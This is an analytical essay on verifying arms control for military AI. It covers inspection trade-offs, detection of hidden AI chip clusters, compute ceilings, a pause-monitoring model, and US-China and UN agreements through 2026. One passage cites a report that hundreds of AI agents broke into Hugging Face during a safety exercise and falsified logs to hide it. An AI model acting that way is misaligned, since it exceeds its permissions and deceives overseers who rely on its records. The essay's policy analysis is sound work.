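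In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might study American stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, negotiators settled on inspecting one production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide incompetence.

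*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar device used under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Good engineering can therefore increase how much verification states will accept by giving inspectors the answer they need and little else.

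The Iraqi case is especially persuasive because captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether inspections threatened the regime. Evidence about Soviet thinking is thinner. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the monitoring trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, because other disagreements might have prevented a deal even if inspections had revealed no secrets.

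### When civilian and military technology look alike

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the monitoring trade-off to AI, using later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on two scales. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, judged by appearance, production methods, deployment patterns and the time needed to convert a civilian version. The second is how deeply a technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, judged by how many uses it has and how cheaply it spreads.

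The two scales correspond roughly to the floor and the ceiling. If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely to catch cheating, which raises the floor. If the technology is widespread, close inspection is more likely to reveal other secrets, which lowers the ceiling.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies. Some moved from one category to another over time, which gave 29 cases.

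| | Few uses | Woven through armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with few problems of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements succeeded through close inspection or narrow limits. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only agreement was a ban on biological weapons with no adequate means of verification. |

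Space technology moved from the best category for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. By the late 1970s, spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both superpowers used satellites widely. When they discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it.

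Vaynman and Volpe also revise one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, the failure of a proposed freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 and the success of SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the difference. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s, but space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and facilities. By 1971, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and still launched from well-known sites. Better satellites and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets both made checking easier, and it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

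Military AI software can look like civilian software, and AI has uses throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest that states try to regulate how they use it instead. Under such rules, a state would learn of some violations only after they had caused harm.

The study's forecast goes beyond its evidence. The study excluded technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, so AI itself would probably not have qualified. Drones and cyber weapons are the nearest cases. The scores for both the technologies and the obstacles to agreement also came from judgments of historical records, so knowing how the negotiations ended could have influenced them.

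"Military AI" also covers things that differ greatly in how easily limits on them could be verified. A program that selects targets can't be seen from outside, while a center with thousands of advanced chips needs buildings, power and cooling, which are easier to detect. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missiles in silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

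### Checking software

Inspectors of nuclear weapons can rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts generally accept as conclusive.

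Even a reliable inspection could soon be out of date. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build a missile. Inspectors could install devices that report every change, but an innocent update on the eve of a war might then look like a violation. Engineers could also build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. That would make cheating harder, but would also stop the owner from fixing mistakes or adapting to a new enemy tactic.

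Some of these problems disappear if a treaty limits physical features instead of software. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. A broad ban is easier to verify because inspectors don't have to determine how autonomous each weapon is. But states would also have to give up weapons that nobody considered especially dangerous, which could make them less willing to sign.

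A treaty could instead regulate behavior that other states can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous warships should act near other vessels and how armed ones should warn others before using force. The ship's code would not matter as long as the ship followed the rules. But a ship that complied in peacetime might not comply in a crisis, because a software update could quickly change its behavior.

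Observers may also be unable to tell what part AI played in an attack. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation into a missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The investigation linked the strike to outdated data in Maven, an AI-driven system that the United States uses for targeting. The damage alone would not have revealed this link. An outside body trying to enforce a rule on AI targeting would often need the attacker's own records.

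Lamberth and Scharre's remaining option is to control computing hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, so even imperfect controls could make cheating difficult. Hardware controls are less effective once a model has been trained, because it needs far less computing power to run and anyone who steals it can copy it.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: stopping known chips from doing forbidden work, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They think inspectors could manage known chips by watching them continuously and cutting the power if necessary. They expect new chips to be fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors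 need.

Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Size of hidden facility | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
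| 100 chips | About 0.1 megawatt | Nothing distinctive; it all fits in a 12-meter container |

In one test, software that looked for data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can also use informants and intercepted messages. A state trying to hide its chips would be harder to monitor, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

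Investigators can also use sales records to estimate how large a hidden cluster of AI chips could be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster, though the untraced chips would not all be in one place.

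How much these gaps matter depends on the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the total number of operations used to train a model, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each cap if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed.

| Ceiling on one training run | With 10,000 hidden chips | With 1,000 hidden chips |
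|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 79 years |

A high ceiling is therefore fairly easy to enforce, while a low one would require inspectors to find facilities that look like ordinary buildings. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the amount needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace, a system that now takes 10^27 operations to train would take a sixteenth as many after three years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in six months instead of eight years. A ceiling that was easy to enforce when the treaty began would no longer stop states from building the systems it was meant to prevent.

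Governments could also try to limit research into better algorithms through a treaty that bans or monitors some of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors could monitor the computing power researchers need to test ideas and the few people who can currently advance the most capable systems. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, after which monitoring the experts would reveal less.

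### Comparing chip-use records with inventories

Daley proposes that the United States and China agree to declare very large training runs in advance, so that each side has warning of what the other is doing. Both countries could still carry out these runs.

Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. An office run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with inventories of chips and other evidence. If the records did not match this evidence, the office could ask to visit the site.

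Suppose a country has declared 50,000 chips, which could run for 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records cover only 30 million hours of work, maintenance and idle time, the missing 6 million hours are enough to keep about 8,300 chips running all month. The gap could be a clerical error or a secret training run, so inspectors would then ask for access. The comparison would not catch chips missing from both the records and the inventory.

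According to Daley, even limited records might show inspectors how quickly a country could assemble computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks were, and which facilities did national security work. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable the country's computing system was. A rival could also store the data, and better AI might later extract secrets from it that nobody could find when the inspectors collected it.

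Daley therefore wants inspectors to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Cryptography may help by proving that a chip did permitted work without revealing what the work was. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather evidence of computing use without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to judge whether that evidence showed compliance.

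Most of the technology that could ease the trade-off is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. These include meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work started in December 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip production may be less concentrated, which would make new chips harder to track.

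Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

Even with better verification tools, states would still have to agree on how much proof is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no instrument could show how many inspections were enough. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests.

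Daley worries about a similar dispute over AI. A government afraid of spying would release less data, its rival would have more doubts and demand more access, and the first government would have more reason to fear spying. Better AI could make this worse by helping inspectors find both violations and secrets. Daley also admits that the proposal depends on both countries wanting warning. If the country ahead expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance, it would have good reason to keep its work secret.

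### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Even if inspectors caught cheating, they might catch it too late. Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain in any repeated game, and growing computing power adds a separate problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem by modeling a pause in advanced AI development between a leader and a laggard that starts six months behind.

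If the leader stopped and the laggard did not, the laggard would take 12 months to close its six-month gap. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances, but as it gets closer, it has less to copy and has to rely on its own research, which slows it down.

Now suppose that both pause. Neither gains any capability, but both keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the laggard starts a secret program later in the pause, it has more computing power and can close the same gap faster, so the leader has less time to discover the program and respond.

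Gan then asks whether monitoring would still be worth its cost. Before paying for monitoring, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if the rival catches it and resumes development. The chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal an active secret program. Cheating doesn't pay if

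1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.056, so *w* must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time for the laggard to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
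|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the capability gap has not changed. Gan discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project that calls for a five-year pause.

Changes to the terms can considerably affect how long the agreement could last. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would sign. A month's delay in restarting development would shorten the agreement to 14.8 months. If both countries did equal safety research during the pause and verified it, the agreement could extend to 25.5 months because a pause would be worth more to each of them.

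More closely matched rivals have less time. A laggard that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it relied on its own research. In that case, the agreement would fail from the start at the original cost of monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, even though, with the same numbers, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced level first. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating in the example, but a laggard that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared a catastrophic defeat would probably demand much more monitoring.

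The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the harm from any secrets it might expose. If a country considered that harm as great as the cost of monitoring, its total cost would double, and in the example it would refuse to sign. The risk of exposing secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, could therefore prevent Gan's agreement before the growth of computing power had any effect.

An agreement could also stop countries from adding chips. A secret program that began late in the pause would then have no more computing power than one that began early, so the time to respond would stop shrinking unless secret research made the existing chips more productive. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is one of the easier tasks, so this limit may be practical, but it would be expensive because civilian companies use the same chips.

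### Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and large training runs

The three kinds of limit differ in what inspectors could see and in what else they would learn.

| What the treaty limits | Evidence available to outsiders | Easiest way to cheat | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Size, range, weapons carried and behavior | Change the software | Weapon performance and tactics |
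| AI in nuclear command | Very little | Change internal systems or procedures | How the country would retaliate |
| Very large training runs | Chips, power use and cooling | Hide chips or use better algorithms | Research plans and computing capacity |

A ban on a visible type of autonomous weapon could be fairly easy to check, especially if it covered every weapon of a certain size, whatever its software. A rule that a person must approve each attack would be much harder to check, because a drone that normally waits for approval might need only a software change to attack without it. Wan and colleagues add that an armed force could find targets with an AI model built for logistics or surveillance. SIPRI reports that states still disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban and which only to restrict, so inspectors do not yet have a settled rule to check.

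Limits on AI in nuclear command look hardest to verify. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably couldn't observe whether a country was complying. Inspectors would have to examine the computers, communications and procedures that a country depends on to retaliate, and knowledge of these could help an enemy disable them. The boundary of nuclear command is also becoming less clear. Fujimoto and Benz report that the United States plans to connect it to a wider military network that uses AI to interpret information for commanders.

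But limits on AI in nuclear command may need less checking than other limits on military AI. A government has reason to keep software from starting a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a weaker temptation to cheat reduces the minimum monitoring an agreement needs, so a promise might have some value even without inspections. That argument is weaker for a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders, because it may want an automatic system to retaliate in their place.

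Very large training runs are the easiest of the three to check, because they need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Whether a limit on them could be verified at an acceptable cost still depends on where governments set it and how soon better algorithms make it obsolete. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run, by using more computing power to work through a problem. A limit on training would also leave out many of the military uses that worry governments, since an army could comply with it and still use smaller models to choose targets.

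## What governments have agreed on military AI

Governments have not yet had to solve these problems of verification, because nothing they have agreed on military AI provides for inspections. The main texts and understandings since 2023 are:

| Date | Who accepted it | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The United States and, in time, more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | Follow voluntary rules for testing and supervising military AI |
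| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Keep humans involved in major military decisions |
| November 21, 2026 | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | Work out an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years |

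### Voluntary rules and the nuclear statement

The United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree to check that new systems comply with the laws of war, test them throughout their working life, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state judges its own compliance. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage in the revision.

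A separate series of international summits on military AI has lost the support of the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in February 2023. China declined to endorse a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024. Thirty-five states endorsed the final text in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but the United States and China did not.

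American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists participants from bodies responsible for foreign affairs, national security, science and commerce, but none from either country's defense ministry.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. According to the White House, both leaders also wanted military AI to develop in a "prudent and responsible manner."

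The joint statement was hard to negotiate, even though it may look like a promise not to do something no sensible government would do anyway. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in Mint that the negotiations took more than a year. The United States had already adopted a similar rule in its 2022 nuclear strategy, but Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree.

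The 2024 statement covers little beyond the final decision. Software could still interpret radar signals, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options from which a leader chooses. A president with ten minutes to pick one of three AI-drafted responses would still satisfy the statement's wording. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

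### A dialogue and an incident channel

Official talks on AI then lapsed. The next step came only in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim at the time mainly as keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

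The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between September 20 and 23. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both passages and explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The dialogue is therefore not limited to systems far beyond human ability.

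China's foreign ministry published a similar account. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The September announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not define an incident or specify what information each side must share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a speech reported on November 11, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the speech.

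In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might be serious enough.

VOA also cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the company responsible for an incident hasn't noticed it, a government can't give prompt warning of it.

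It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and The Korea Times had expected their meeting to be the promised exchange. But the published accounts of what they agreed do not mention a session led by Bessent and He. If the leaders' conversation counts, the two countries met their deadline, though without the technical discussion Bessent had described.

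### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding reaches well beyond nuclear weapons, but its terms are vague. The fullest account comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. He described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
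- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would have different effects on real weapons.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes a missile strike and an officer approves it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
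| An officer starts a large attack in which drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| A ship's defenses shoot down a missile without waiting for approval | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A cyber defense program retaliates against a foreign network on its own | Forbidden | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage |

The first version would rule out some defenses that are useful only because they react faster than people can. The third would permit nearly everything armed forces now want from autonomous weapons, as long as someone gave the order to begin. It would barely affect the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced less than a week after the September summit (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

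China's account is broader still. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to "ensure that AI remains under human control," as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could apply equally to civilian chatbots and weapons. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor compliance.

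Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. The claim is plausible for nuclear launch, where speed is seldom worth the risk of a mistake, but less so for drone warfare, where a side that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which need not use AI. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

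The conference left that question open, and the states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and points out that a binding instrument is still possible.

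About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. Decisions require consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

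A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states had supported negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of them are not parties to the convention. Some observers and former military officers therefore think governments should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters could then write stricter rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules would not bind either country, just as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions does not.

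### Confidence-building or arms control?

An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defense, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and nobody can verify or enforce them. They might still help the two governments avoid a war that neither wants. The article mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran.

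The Cold War offers several precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on measures to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. The hotline later led to centers for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks. In 2013 the two countries extended the centers' work to cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used this link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

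Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks finds some value even in this, because a state that stops doing what others expect may give them early warning.

The article is right that the September dialogue and telephone line are not arms control, because neither limits any weapon. Its reference to verification matters less, because some arms control agreements have no verification, including the 1925 ban on using poison gas.

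By that standard, the 2024 nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding are closer to arms control than the September measures. Both restrict how a state may use a weapon, at least on paper. The 2024 statement is fairly specific about what it forbids, but the Shenzhen understanding's prohibition is unclear because its meaning has not been settled.

### Red lines and the meaning of "human control"

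Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more specific proposals shortly before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security that has met since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their recommendations, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

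Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes two explicit red lines: AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

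Jiang thinks the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Without one, each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy and truthfully claim to be keeping the same promise. One might mean that a person approves every target, and the other that a person starts the mission and can call it off.

After Trump and Xi's May summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments both spoke of "strategic stability." In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found from their official accounts that they meant different things by the phrase, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity." Such ambiguity is less useful in a rule for weapons, because officers have to know what the rule permits before a crisis begins.

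A hotline also has to work quickly. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted in The Straits Times, says Chinese officials will not speak to American officials until top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks might be over by then.

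Even a prompt answer over a hotline may be false. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI system inside its nuclear command network and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Its rival would send a quick explanation after 80 percent of accidents, but would also send a false one after 40 percent of attacks. A message raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 67 percent, while silence lowers it to 25 percent. So a hotline could make a crisis worse if one side expected an answer and the other's bureaucracy was too slow to give one. Regular test calls would help by showing both governments how long an answer normally takes.

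### How the record compares with the explanations

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in stability and savings | Early agreement on accidents and nuclear use, then limits that save money | Agreement on the first two, but no limits that save money |
| Advantage | Each side protects its lead and tries to restrict its rival | The United States restricts China's access to chips and rejects limits on its own progress |
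| Racing theory | Limits on capability only if the gap is moderate and a race costs a lot compared with the prize | No limits on capability |
| Monitoring trade-off | Promises that need little inspection | No inspections in any text |
| Skepticism | Promises that change few existing plans | Little sign that any promise has changed a weapons program |

The stability view best explains which subjects the United States and China chose. Both would lose from an accidental nuclear war, and they began with nuclear use before moving to incidents and other military decisions. The view explains spending less well, since the Trump administration asked for a large increase in AI funding in the same year.

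American conduct outside the agreements fits the advantage view. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to share its technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries.

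China is also suspicious of American motives, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. But the advantage view also predicts hard bargaining over whose strengths to limit, and there is no public sign of that. The United States has tried to limit China's computing power without negotiating.

Racing theory is harder to test because people disagree about how far the United States leads China. Trump puts the lead at a year to eighteen months, while Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far ahead refuses a deal, and so does a laggard that has nearly caught up. The lack of limits on military AI therefore fits either view of the gap. It would count against the theory only if analysts could show independently that the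 gap was moderate and the race expensive.

The monitoring trade-off has not really been tested either. As far as the public record shows, the United States and China have not broken off negotiations on a military AI limit over inspections. Trump says he rejects limits because the United States is ahead. Negotiators may still have avoided such limits because they knew inspections would be unacceptable, but only internal records would show that.

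The motives of states in the UN talks are also hard to tell apart. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, oppose binding rules. They may want to keep an advantage, doubt that a rival's software can be checked, or simply plan to use the weapons. Many of the states that want a treaty would give up less by signing one. Publishing each government's objections to particular clauses would help to separate these motives.

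Skeptics can explain almost everything agreed so far, because states give up little by keeping these promises. The year of bargaining over the nuclear statement is slightly harder for them to explain. If the statement changed nothing, it is odd that Chinese officials resisted it for so long, unless they were concerned about Russia's reaction rather than their own weapons.

### Do modest steps lead to limits?

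Sullivan argues for starting small. Nuclear arms control took years to design and decades of diplomacy to maintain, and the 2024 statement showed that the two countries could discuss AI risks while competing. Modest steps could also prepare for later limits. Officials who have agreed on what counts as an incident will find it easier to write a rule against causing one, and companies that report accidents to their own governments will leave records that an inspector could later use.

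A confidence-building measure that comes shortly before an arms limit may not have caused it. The hotline of 1963 is a common example of a modest first step, because the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed within weeks, but the Cuban missile crisis probably helped to produce both. The superpowers also signed their agreement on naval incidents in the same week of May 1972 as the ABM Treaty.

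The opposite worry is that modest steps will take the place of limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Leaders can announce a new dialogue as an achievement, which may ease public pressure for anything more demanding. Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about the UN conference, where states extended talks that had already lasted more than ten years.

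Events after the 2024 statement give the critics some support. Official AI talks did not resume until 2026, and Kimball wrote that September that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. But the American presidency changed hands two months after the Lima meeting, so the gap may be due more to the change of government than to any weakness in the statement.

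It is also unclear whether the two countries could have agreed to stricter limits in 2026. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most their relations allow. If so, the dialogue and the channel did not take the place of a better agreement. Critics have a stronger case at the UN, where about 100 states already wanted binding rules and could have started writing them without the countries that objected.

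Kimball proposes several steps on nuclear weapons that would show whether the principle of human control is becoming a limit. The nuclear-armed states could formally commit to human control, report regularly on where they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. They could also discuss automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI systems from taking actions that lead toward nuclear war. The audits would raise the monitoring trade-off again. A formal commitment and a shared definition would reveal much less, so governments could agree on those first.
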